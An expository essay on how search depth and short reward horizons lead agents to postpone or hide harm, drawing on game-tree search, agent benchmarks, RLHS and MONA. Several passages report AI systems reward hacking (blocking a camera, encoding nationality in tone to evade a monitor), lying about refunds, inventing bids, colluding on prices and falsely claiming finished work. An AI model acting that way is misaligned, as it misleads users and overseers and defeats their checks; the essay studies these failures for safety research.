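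### Averaging the scores

Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used, averages the scores found below a move instead of taking the best or worst one. Averaging avoids selecting extreme errors, but Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) showed in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that more search can still lead to worse decisions, for another reason.

Suppose a player is winning a game in which every position offers two moves, and whoever is winning always has one move that keeps the win and one that loses it. After the opponent's first reply, all the positions below the player's right move are won for the player, and so are half of those below the wrong one, because the opponent may blunder. After the player's next move the shares are 50 and 25 percent, and after the opponent's next reply they are 75 and 62.5 percent. The gap halves with every move. A search that spreads its effort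 evenly and averages the results therefore finds a smaller difference between the two first moves the deeper it looks, even if it scores every position perfectly.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that more search can lead to worse choices if the search puts enough weight on exploring moves it has tried less often. In experiments with more ordinary settings, they generated 500 games of each type and let the search examine between 10 and 100,000 positions. When every wrong move was decisive, more search led to worse choices at every setting they tried. When 90 percent of wrong moves were decisive, this happened mainly in games with many possible moves and with searches that explored widely, and the effect almost disappeared at 50 percent.

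Nguyen and Ramanujan's scores were modeled on those of a strong chess engine and had many distinct values, so a finer scale does not by itself prevent pathology. Unforgiving positions don't guarantee pathology either. In 40 to 50 percent of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed who would win, yet chess programs have generally gained from searching deeper. The danger of choosing a wrong move is the same throughout Nguyen and Ramanujan's games, while in chess it varies from one part of the tree to another.

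### Searching without an opponent

A language agent usually has no opponent, so route planning is closer to its situation than two-player games are. Bulitko et al. (2003) showed in *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* that deeper lookahead can also lead a single agent to worse actions. Luštrek and Bulitko then studied 1,000 route-finding problems in *Thinking Too Much*, using maps from a commercial computer game and lookahead depths from one to ten.

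In more than 90 percent of the problems, at least one increase in depth gave a longer route, but each problem offered nine chances for this to happen. Much of the effect came from the search method. The agent searched again only after walking to the edge of the area it had already searched, so it searched less often when it searched deeper. When it searched after every move, as receding-horizon agents do, the share fell to about 40 percent. The agent also corrected its distance estimates as it travelled, which helped shallow searches more than deep ones. When Luštrek and Bulitko tested single decisions without such corrections, a deeper search replaced an optimal move with a worse one in only 3.9 percent of the locations.

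One explanation applies directly to hopeful judges. The agent estimated the remaining distance as if there were no more obstacles, so its estimates were never too high. A search that picks the lowest of many such estimates is likely to pick one that is far too low, and a deeper search has more estimates to pick from.

Suppose an agent considers three actions at each step, all of them bad, and follows the path its judge scores highest. Suppose also that the judge wrongly rates 5 percent of bad paths as complete, which gives them a perfect score, and that its errors are independent. If the agent looks one step ahead, there are three paths, and the chance that at least one gets a perfect score by mistake is 14 percent. The chance rises to 37 percent with nine paths at two steps and 75 percent with 27 paths at three.

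WebDreamer is less exposed to this because it averages the ratings of several simulations. But averaging will not remove a mistake that the judge repeats for every path that begins with a deletion. Averaging can also hide a good plan. If one continuation after a migration leads to a safe server and several others go wrong, migration may get a low average rating even though the agent could choose the good continuation.

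### How much of this applies to language agents

Coarse evaluation is the condition that language agents most clearly meet. WebDreamer's judge has three ratings, and DynaWeb's reward has two values. Averaging many ratings gives a finer number, but the extra precision reflects how much the judge's answers vary, which may have little to do with how much better one state is than another. Chen and Chen's judge was less coarse, using a nine-point scale and weighting each rating by the probability the model gave it.

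The number of branches is harder to assess. A web page may contain dozens of links and buttons, but agents typically compare only three to five candidates per step and look a few steps ahead, so the search tree has few leaves. This probably limits how much errors accumulate. An agent with a larger search budget would lose some of that protection.

Nearby states are more alike in some tasks than in others. In the household game, a possible but inferior action added 1.51 steps on average, so most mistakes were minor. Ding and colleagues note that a web page often changes only in part after an action, though two pages that look alike can still differ greatly in value. Placing an order or deleting the only copy of a file can create a permanent difference between two otherwise similar states. On the server, one more deletion changes little until the last day when migration is possible.

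The available experiments on search depth show no clear case of pathology in the classical sense. When Koh and colleagues searched real web pages, success rose with every increase in depth they tested. Nguyen and colleagues used real screenshots and found no consistent decline as depth increased. WebDreamer lost part of its advantage at greater depth, but the steps it imagined contained errors, whereas the game programs computed the result of each move exactly.

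Average success rates could still hide decisions that got worse with depth, as the route-finding results show. To find them, an experimenter could give the judge real previews of different lengths and compare its choices on tasks where mistakes are easy to undo with its choices on tasks where they are permanent. If the results from games carry over, longer previews should help in the first group and help less, or do harm, in the second. Nguyen and Ramanujan similarly recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before deploying a tree search.

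Abramson's remedy would also be easy to try. For the server, the equivalent of a decided board is a disk that will fill before anyone can complete a migration. An ordinary program could check for this at every leaf, using only the free space, the daily growth and the time a migration takes, and override the judge's score.

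## Whether language agents postpone or hide harm in practice

Several explanations could account for a log full of deletions, so a postponed outage alone does not prove the horizon effect. Three signs together would prove it. First, the harm appears in the agent's lookahead, so the agent did not miss it. Second, the chosen action delays the harm without reducing it, so the action is not a partial repair. Third, when an experimenter changes the lookahead depth, the date of the harm moves with it, which ties the delay to the point where the search stops.

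### A test for all three signs

Suppose a language model manages a copy of a server with a simulated clock. As before, the disk will fill in three steps, which carries a penalty of 10. A one-step delay carries a penalty of 1, and migrating carries a penalty of 4. A search program has the model predict where each plan leads over the next k steps and rate the results. As in the proofs by Wang and colleagues, nothing after step k counts.

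The experimenter first reads the stored predictions to see whether they include a full disk. In some runs they also change the forecast, as in the earlier test for myopic agents, to check that it affects the agent's choice. They then restore the starting state and run the server again without the deletion. If the same outage arrives one step sooner with the same penalty of 10, the deletion only delayed it.

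Finally, the experimenter varies k. In these runs the agent carries out its whole first plan and then does nothing, because replanning at every step would hide the date the first plan was aimed at. An agent with the horizon effect deletes just enough files to push the failure one step past the end of its plan, which the other explanations do not predict.

| Why the agent deletes files | Full disk among the predictions | When the disk fills at depths 3, 4 and 5 | Choice at depth 7 |
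|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon effect | yes | steps 4, 5 and 6 | migrate |
| Its world model leaves out the database's growth | no | does not depend on depth | delete |
| It ignores the later steps it predicts | yes | does not depend on depth | delete |
| Training rewarded only a short period | perhaps | does not depend on depth | delete |

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, and none of the closest studies shows all three signs. The experiments that did vary lookahead depth, on websites and desktop computers, measured whether the agent finished short tasks, not what happened afterwards.

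General surveys of agent failures don't show whether agents postpone harm either. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and made the tasks longer in controlled steps. They define "horizon" as the smallest number of actions a task requires, not how far the agent looks ahead. Planning and memory failures became dominant as the tasks grew longer. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories, but none is for postponed harm. The model would probably put an agent that kept deleting files under planning errors, along with one that deleted a database backup before it had finished copying the data.

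### Code that agents have to extend

*Technical debt* is a coding shortcut that works today but makes later changes harder. Most coding benchmarks can't detect it because the task ends when the tests pass. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents build a program and then extend their own code through several rounds of new requirements, with a total of 196 rounds across 36 problems.

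In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. The second round adds support for JavaScript and C++, later rounds add searches by code structure and automatic fixes, and the fifth and last round adds support for Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program in the first round has to rewrite much of it in the second and again in the fifth.

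None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test in 14.8 percent of rounds. The average cost of a round rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, and the share of rounds in which the code passed the tests of core features fell from 64.6 to 35.5 percent.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured *structural erosion*, the concentration of a program's complexity in a few overgrown functions. They weighted each function by its number of independent paths times the square root of its length, then calculated the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. This share rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs, compared with 53 percent of 473 human-run projects. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds, because the model copied the same few lines to handle each new option.

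This resembles the server agent's daily deletions, but the first sign is missing. The coding agent sees each requirement only when it arrives, and it starts each round with the code but without the earlier conversation. It could guess that more features will follow, but nobody recorded whether it did. The second sign is doubtful too, because the disk will fill up whatever the server agent does, while a shortcut in code creates a new problem.

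It is also unclear how much the messy code contributed to the later failures. A prompt that warned against bloated code cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent, and the cost per round rose. If erosion were the main reason for the later failures, cleaner code should have helped. A prompt that made the agent write a plan first comes closest to a change in lookahead, though a plan can't cover requirements that the agent hasn't seen. This prompt also lowered erosion, to 0.29, but the code still deteriorated from round to round.

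Later demands are easier to see in the benchmark *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). It uses 100 pairs of versions of real programs, separated by an average of 233 days of development, and has agents change the older version to pass the newer version's tests. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses the data, reports that the published release has 226 tasks. In each of up to 20 iterations, one agent reads the failing tests and writes at most five requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

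The score for an iteration, a, is the share of the gap in passing tests that the agents have closed, and it is negative if they have broken more than they fixed. The overall score is a weighted average,

(γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

where n = N is the last iteration and a γ above 1 favours later ones. Suppose one pair of agents scores 0.6 in each of three iterations and another scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. At γ = 1 both average 0.6. At γ = 2 the second pair gets 0.73, and at γ = 0.5 only 0.47.

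Most of the 20 models broke a previously passing test in more than three quarters of the tasks, and only two models, both Claude Opus, did so in fewer than half. For 12 models, this happened more often in later iterations. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models meet the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones, which would produce this pattern without any postponed harm.

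The first agent can see all the failing tests, so it can see part of what lies ahead. But it postpones most of the work because its instructions limit it to five requirements. The next test run usually reveals any breakage. Raising γ changes how the benchmark scores a run, not how far ahead the agents look, so SWE-CI does not show the third sign either.

### Running a simulated business

An agent running a business has more chances to put off a loss, because it can cut spending or take on bad work to get through the month. The first well-known test of this kind was *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, in which an agent orders stock and sets prices for a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often got worse over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor as covering a full simulated year and adding dishonest suppliers and delayed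 deliveries.

Both are weak tests of delayed harm. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out that most consequences in them are immediate, so an agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day. They built *YC-Bench*, a simulated start-up in which consequences accumulate. The agent begins with $200,000 and spends a year accepting contracts. Each completed contract brings in money but permanently raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it. About a third of clients are traps, whose contracts need far more work than advertised, and a missed deadline costs 35 percent of the advertised fee.

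Only five of 12 models made a profit on average. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with $1.27 million. Failure to spot the bad clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies, and half the models accepted those clients' contracts more often than chance would predict. The agent could see only its last 20 turns and its own notes, and in about two thirds of the runs it never noted which clients to avoid. This is a failure to learn from the past, because an agent that doesn't know a client is bad doesn't foresee a loss it could postpone.

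The growing payroll is more like the server's database, since the agent can see it and work out when the money will run out. He and colleagues describe models that spread their work over many clients and then declined because of salary costs. They do not report whether those models foresaw the decline and took contracts to delay it.

In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days and must submit a weekly forecast of its cash four weeks ahead. It starts with $1 million and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. Spending on research or advertising may take weeks to bring in revenue, and a fall in quality first shows up as complaints and cancellations.

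Of 48 runs by 16 models, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Only three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and none matched the $15.8 million made by a fixed set of rules that used no language model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash much more accurately in the first weeks than three weaker models did.

Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour looks most like postponement. According to its notes, it settled early into spending less, waiting and protecting its cash, and its best run ended with about $71,000. Cutting costs delays bankruptcy but also reduces spending on attracting customers. Still, an agent that sees no profitable investment should cut costs, so the notes alone don't show that it could see a better choice.

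GPT-5.6 Sol let its customer base shrink to zero by day 420 and finished its best run with $11.3 million. A real company with no customers would have no future, but the simulation counts only cash on day 500. This agent may have planned correctly for a fixed deadline, like the server agent whose company scraps the server at step five. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, points out that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

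Chen and his co-authors also shortened the simulation to 50 days, and every model they tested still ended with less than it started with. This changed the length of the task, not how far the agent looked ahead. The result suggests that many failures have little to do with distant consequences, although 50 days may be too short for early spending to pay off.

The weekly forecasts could supply the first sign. The records of every run have been released, so someone could look for weeks in which the agent predicted a shortfall and then made a choice that moved it to the fifth week, just beyond the forecast. Asking the agent to forecast two weeks or eight would begin to test the third sign, provided the agent used those forecasts to make decisions. It may submit a forecast only because it has to, and decide in some other way.

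### A clinic with a full calendar

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives the most literal example of postponement, in agents that share a scarce resource. It compares teams in which each person has their own agent with teams in which a single coordinator acts for everyone. The 77 scenarios cover four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue of software changes before a release, group orders and bookings, and a clinic.

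The clinic's calendar is full when patients with urgent problems begin to call. To fit an urgent patient in before the deadline, an agent has to move a routine appointment and find a new time for the patient who was moved. A case counts as a success only if the agent does both. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other succeeded in 70.5 percent of cases, and the coordinator succeeded in 84.3 percent.

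When Opus 5's agents failed an urgent patient, they often booked that patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. They did this for 75 percent of the missed patients who had explained everything in one call and 57 percent of those whose information arrived over several calls. Lack of information does not explain most of these failures. Among missed patients in the several-call group, some agent on the team had all the facts about the urgency by the end in 80 percent of cases, and the agent handling the booking had them in 57 percent.

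So the agents often had the information to foresee the harm, which is part of the first sign. But a later appointment delays the treatment, and the harm still arrives at the patient's deadline. In the horizon effect, the harm itself would be delayed. The agents also found the later slots by looking further into the calendar, and nothing suggests that looking even further would have changed their choices.

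Changing the instructions did change the agents' behavior. Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to offer urgent patients only same-day visits, to act on information that came through another caller, and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent, above the coordinator's rate. For Opus 5, all three sets of instructions they tried brought success to at least 93.8 percent, and the sets had the stricter booking rule in common. Since that rule added no lookahead, the agents' priorities explain the failures better than their planning depth does.

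In the computing-budget setting, teams with Opus 5 achieved 30 percent of the best possible value and coordinators achieved 64 percent. In larger teams, fewer agents did anything. The loss here falls on other people's jobs rather than on a later date. An agent can neglect both kinds of loss because neither counts in its own score, but only delayed losses involve a planning horizon.

### Rewards that stop too early

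All these agents may have learned their habits from training that rewarded quick results. If so, rewarding results over a longer period should change their behaviour. Chen and colleagues found a hint of this in SWE-CI. When they gave more weight to late iterations, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, and models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba rose. Models from the same company usually moved in the same direction, and they conjecture that this is because the companies train their models differently. But the companies' models also differ in many other ways, and outsiders can't check how they were trained.

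*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison involving reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. In the main task, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The customer wants a certain feature, such as a screen with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which products have it. A customer who buys nothing gets a utility of 0, and one who buys an unsuitable product gets −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid.

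Under ordinary RLHF, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as it ends. This rewards the chatbot for raising customers' hopes, and the chatbot learned to claim features that the products lacked. RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a world model then shows whether the product has the feature. The evaluator then rates the advice knowing the outcome.

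A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator in training. With Llama-2-7B, a small model, as the chatbot, immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight feedback produced a rating of 0.41 and a utility of 0.18. When the small model also served as its own world model, its utility was still 0.12. Its predictions were less accurate, but the chatbot could not influence them through what it said, because the simulator does not need the conversation to predict an outcome.

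Liang and colleagues then tested another small model on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 0.64 | 0.23 |

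The two chatbots were about equally popular at the end of the conversation, so a company that collected ratings then would see no reason to prefer either. The experiment is good evidence that the timing of feedback can cause harm that appears later. It does not show the horizon effect, because the chatbot caused the bad purchase instead of delaying it, and because the researchers varied the period that training covered, not how far ahead the chatbot looked. The outcome was a single purchase, and the researchers acknowledge that simulating one step may not be enough when consequences unfold over many stages.

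Their theory treats ordinary RLHF as feedback with N = 0 steps of hindsight. Cutting the outcome off after N steps distorts the comparison of two models by at most γᴺ⁺¹ × (r̄ − r̲)/(1 − γ), where r̄ and r̲ are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and 0.05 at N = 50. Like Lattimore and Hutter's bound, it becomes small only because later rewards are discounted, so a small value is no reason to worry less about a slow outage.

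A short reward period can also limit how far ahead an agent's search accounts for reward. Search programs often score their leaves with a learned *value estimate*, which predicts the total reward still to come. If every training episode stops after T steps and the trainer counts nothing beyond that, the estimate can include at most the T steps after the leaf. An agent that searches k steps and adds this estimate therefore accounts for at most k + T steps.

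If each deletion on the server delays the problem by one step, the agent migrates once it takes account of seven steps. An agent that searches three steps ahead would therefore need an estimate learned from episodes of at least four steps. In the slower version, each deletion delays the problem by a week, and the agent needs to take account of 31 days. If it searches three days ahead and learned from one-week episodes, it covers ten days and continues to delete files. It would need 28-day training episodes to migrate.

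This is the best case. If the estimate also depends on how much of the episode is left, it will be zero for the final state whether the data are safe or the disk is about to fill. The trainer can replace that zero with the model's own estimate of what comes next. But if no episode ever reached a full disk, no reward has ever lowered the estimate to reflect the harm a full disk does.

### The case for keeping the horizon short

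Rewarding agents over longer periods is the obvious response, but it creates a safety risk because it can encourage multi-step *reward hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not have wanted. In a multi-step hack, the early actions are useful only because they make a later reward easier to get. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that a trainer can remove the incentive for these hacks by not counting later rewards towards earlier actions.

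If training rewards a server agent for a whole year without disk alarms, the agent has a reason to learn to migrate the data, but also to disable the alarm in January. If training counts only the immediate reward, the agent gains nothing from either action.

Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to restore only the good kind of foresight. The agent learns to maximise

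immediate reward + approval

for each action separately. An overseer gives the approval by judging how useful the action will be later, without waiting to see what happens. In the terms of the earlier formula, this is a planner of depth one with the approval as its leaf evaluation. Migrating costs 3 more than deleting, so the agent learns to migrate if the overseer's approval favours migration by more than 3.

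Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate tests that it never saw.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to describe the same finances more favourably for some nationalities and to use the tone to decide.

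The language-model experiments had only two steps, so the evidence on longer periods comes from a small grid game. The agent is meant to push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the game. If it first obstructs the camera with another block, it can collect the reward twice. Agents were more likely to block the camera when training took more steps into account. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces the result, reports a rate of 91.5 percent under ordinary training and 0.0 percent under MONA.

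The original experiment also shows why a very short period is not always best. One step was enough with a perfect overseer. When Farquhar and colleagues added errors to the approval, the agent had to take account of more steps to do the task well, but there was still a range of steps in which it performed well without blocking the camera. For a real task, nobody knows in advance where that range lies, or whether it includes the date of a slow outage.

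Approval can fail to make up for the agent's short planning horizon in several ways. An overseer who doesn't know that the database is growing will approve a deletion every day, and the agent will learn to make the same mistake. The agent also has an incentive to make bad actions look good to the overseer, since approval is part of its reward. And it won't learn a plan whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder but which turned out to be brilliant.

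A trained model could replace the human overseer, but this is difficult even in the grid game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports small pilot runs in which the best learned overseer prevented all camera blocking, but the agent mostly failed to learn the task. It did what the designers wanted in only 11.9 percent of cases, compared with 99.9 percent under a perfect overseer.

MONA and RLHS differ on where foresight should come from. In RLHS, Liang and colleagues show evaluators a simulated outcome because they don't trust them to predict it. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues avoid relying on outcomes because an agent can learn to produce ones that only look good. When they based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone.

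RLHS blocks one such route by keeping the conversation away from the simulator that predicts the outcome, but the simulated customer still reads the chatbot's words before deciding, much as the fixed model read the summary. The choice between the methods so depends on which judgment is more reliable. Disk growth is easy to simulate, and a full disk is hard to mistake for a success, so hindsight feedback suits the server if the agent can't tamper with the measurements. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA is probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and propose it for later ones whose plans people can't follow.

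### Accidents of timing and deliberate concealment

In most of these studies, the harm goes unnoticed because someone stopped checking before it appeared. The coding agent doesn't know the next requirement, and the shopping chatbot gets its rating before the customer opens the box, so the harm can stay hidden without either agent intending it.

The loan experiment is harder to classify because the evidence is mixed on whether the model learned to evade the monitor. Its reward included a penalty for mentioning nationality, and its summaries did hide its use of nationality. But in one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still put the information in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality and that training built on this habit. Information can therefore be hidden without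 any sign that the model was trying to avoid being caught.

The clearest reports of deliberate deception come from tests in which agents run a vending machine business. In *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent is told to maximise its bank balance after a year. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, ahead of Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, the company behind the benchmark, Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 did not, but it still fixed prices with competitors after considering in its reasoning whether someone might report it for collusion.

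A short planning horizon would not produce that question. TechRadar also describes an earlier trial in which a model promised refunds that it never processed. The cause is less clear there, because the same model told customers it would meet them in person wearing a blue blazer. An unpaid refund can be a lie or a symptom of general confusion, and the payment records look the same in either case.

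TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later invented bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Agents in that test could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. The agent therefore had little reason to conceal anything from management, and ignoring a complaint may show only that refunds lowered its score. Inventing a bid is deceptive, however, because it works only if the supplier believes it.

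The server experiment could distinguish postponement from concealment if the agent knew when someone would next inspect the disk. The agent would look ten steps ahead, far enough that one with only the horizon effect would migrate. If it instead deletes just enough files to get past the inspection, and the timing of the outage changes with the timing of the inspection, its lookahead depth is not the cause. It may still have treated the inspection as an ordinary deadline. An attempt to raise the alarm threshold would be stronger evidence of concealment, because raising it frees no disk space and affects only who finds out.

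## Quiescence search: evaluating only settled states

Quiescence search plays out the captures at a leaf because a piece count means little in the middle of an exchange. A language agent that likewise scored only settled states would not score a server as healthy when its plan ends with the disk about to fill.

### How the search works

At each leaf, the program first scores the position as it stands. This score is a floor, because the player to move can decline every capture and should get at least that much. The program then tries each capture and repeats the procedure from the opponent's side. A capture's score replaces the floor only if it is higher, and the search ends when no captures remain or none improves the result.

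```
settle(position):
    best = score(position)            # the floor: capture nothing
    for each capture in position:
        value = -settle(position after the capture)
        best = max(best, value)
    return best
```

The scores are from the point of view of the player to move, so the minus sign converts the opponent's score.

Suppose material is equal at a leaf, it is White's turn, and the only captures form a single sequence. A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop 3 and a pawn 1.

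| Last capture | White's lead if play stops here | White's lead after the best choices from here |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 2 |
| White's bishop takes a rook | 5 | 2 |
| Black's pawn takes the bishop | 2 | 2 |
| White's queen takes the pawn | 3 | −6 |
| Black's queen takes the queen | −6 | −6 |

A program that stopped after the first capture would score White 5 points ahead, and one that had to play every capture would score White 6 points behind. Quiescence search returns a lead of 2, because White can win a rook for a bishop and then choose not to take the pawn.

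Quiescence search takes little computation for the accuracy it provides. Beal, who studied game-playing programs, compared it with searching every move to a fixed depth and then counting material. The fixed-depth search needed about four plies to make as few errors as a capture search, and it examined about 50 times as many positions.

### From Turing's dead positions to the null move

The idea is older than the first working chess program. Alan Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote rules for a chess machine in 1948, before they had a computer to run them. Turing explained in *Chess* (1953) that the machine was to examine every move by White and every reply by Black, then follow only moves such as recaptures, captures of undefended pieces and checkmates. He called a position "dead" when none of these moves remained. In other positions, the machine could choose between the best capture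 and the score the position would have if it were dead. That score is the floor in the algorithm above.

Turing admitted that his rules gave no defence against forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In a game he annotated, Black made a fork that the rules had not detected in advance, and White answered with a rook move that Turing labelled "Heads in the sand!" He used the same label for White's move twelve moves later, which gave up a rook for a pawn just before Black checkmated.

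These moves look like early cases of the horizon effect, but they are weak evidence because Turing calculated them by hand. Friedel and Kasparov (2017) report in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* that a program built from his rules disagreed with the recorded game in ten places. On the fifth move, for example, Turing chose a bishop move that loses a pawn once all the captures are played out.

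Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, argued that a simple scoring formula works only in "relatively quiescent positions", the phrase that gave the method its name. Under his rough test, a position is unsettled if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if certain checks are possible. He proposed that the program search until it reaches a settled position, looking at least two moves ahead but no more than about ten.

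Without such a limit, the search could take far too long. At a symposium, the statistician I. J. Good estimated that analysing one position might take anything from a tenth of a second to a hundred years. He suggested considering only moves above a certain threshold of forcefulness, and raising that threshold when the machine was short of time or already deep in a line. His remarks were published with those of MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*.

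In 1990 Beal published a version of quiescence search that needs no list of forceful moves. It uses a *null move*, in which a player passes the turn. Chess forbids passing, but a program can still calculate what would happen. In nearly every position some real move is better than passing, so the score after a pass can serve as a lower bound on the position's value.

Beal's program then tries every move, including quiet ones. If the score counts only material, a quiet move leaves it unchanged, so the opponent can pass and the line ends there. A capture changes the score, so the program searches further, even though it has no rule that singles out captures.

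A second level of the same procedure can use the result of the capture search in place of the material count. At this level, a move matters if it changes what later captures can win, so the program also follows checks, attacks, defences and blocks. It considers an average of about four of the roughly 35 legal moves in each position. With checkmate recognition added, this two-level search solved 276 of 300 tactical puzzles from a chess book. Belle, the program that earned a master rating, had solved 273, and Beal estimated that his program could match that score with a fifteenth of the effort.

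### Why it works in chess, and where it fails

Chess suits this method because the moves that upset a material count are few, easy to recognise and soon exhausted. The rules define a capture exactly, and a game has at most 30 captures because each one removes a piece and kings cannot be captured. Checks and serious threats leave the opponent few sensible replies, so they are easier to calculate than other moves, as Shannon noted.

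Quiescence search can find only trouble that its definition of a forcing move covers. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) describes a common rule that follows only recaptures on one square. This rule detects the loss of a queen that takes a defended knight, but it misses a capture elsewhere on the board. Following all captures corrects that error but still misses the quiet pawn push that traps the bishop in Berliner's example.

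Beal's two-level search should find the pawn push, because the push attacks a piece. The search might still miss a threat that takes two quiet moves to prepare. Adding levels would catch more threats but enlarge the search. Beal warned that his method stops being worthwhile when the score is fine-grained. Almost any move then changes the score a little, so few lines end early. An agent could have the same problem if a language model rates its states on a hundred-point scale. It would need a threshold, much like Good's, for how much the score must change before a state counts as unsettled.

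How well the null move works also depends on the game. In a *zugzwang*, every legal move makes the player's position worse, so passing would be better than any of them and the score after a pass is too high to serve as a floor. Such positions are rare in chess but matter more in Othello, where, according to Plaat, programs either avoid null moves or use them differently. Plaat adds that even in chess, programmers have to experiment a lot to get quiescence search to work.

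### What a settled state would be for an agent

For a language agent, a state could count as settled if nothing already under way is likely to change its score sharply. The table lists five proposed conditions and the part of each that an ordinary program could check.

| Condition | What a program can check | What needs judgment |
|---|---|---|
| No running processes | Whether every job the agent started has ended | Which processes are meant to keep running |
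| No unverified changes | Whether the tests passed after the last change | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
| No unmet obligations | Whether any recorded task or deadline is open | Whether a message contained a promise |
| No resource trending towards a limit | When the resource will run out at its present rate | Which resources matter and whether the rate will last |
| No other party yet to respond | Whether a registered request has an answer | Whether somebody who was never asked will object |

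The server passes most of these checks after a deletion. The deletion has finished, the agent can confirm the free space, and it isn't waiting for a reply from anyone. The server fails the fourth check because the database is still growing.

Forgetting a running process can ruin a task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max started a forecasting job in the background, promised to check the results later and ended its turn. No user was there to continue the conversation. The surrounding software killed the job, and the agent scored zero because it had never written down a decision.

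A program could have caught this. In *Sema Code* (2026), a framework for coding agents, every background task is running, completed, failed or stopped. But the server's database has to run indefinitely, so somebody must first decide which processes should end.

An agent's claim to have verified its work is harder to check because the agent may sincerely believe it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to confirm that a feature worked. The agent replied that it had reviewed the documents and code, run checks and found all ten tasks complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column.

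A check should therefore look at the system itself instead of the agent's report. In its experiments, *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) defines the state the user asked for and tests whether the system reached it. Such checks can also contain mistakes. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which read success from a structured record of its environment, rebuilt that environment three times after finding defects, two of them in how the environment checked times.

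An agent that is waiting for someone else can look the same as one that has finished. *The Agent Board* (2026) describes a system in which a waiting agent has no process, no open connection and no scheduled check. The software can distinguish it from a finished agent only by its registered *watch*, which wakes the agent when the other party responds. If the agent forgot to register one, a program would wrongly treat the state as settled.

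Even an apparently missing response may mislead an agent. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026), which describes software for managing deployed agents, notes that a provider may already have carried out a request while the agent is still waiting for confirmation. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents whose subtasks finish at different times, some late results overturn provisional information that the main agent has already used. A leaf that depends on provisional information is unsettled even if it passes every current check.

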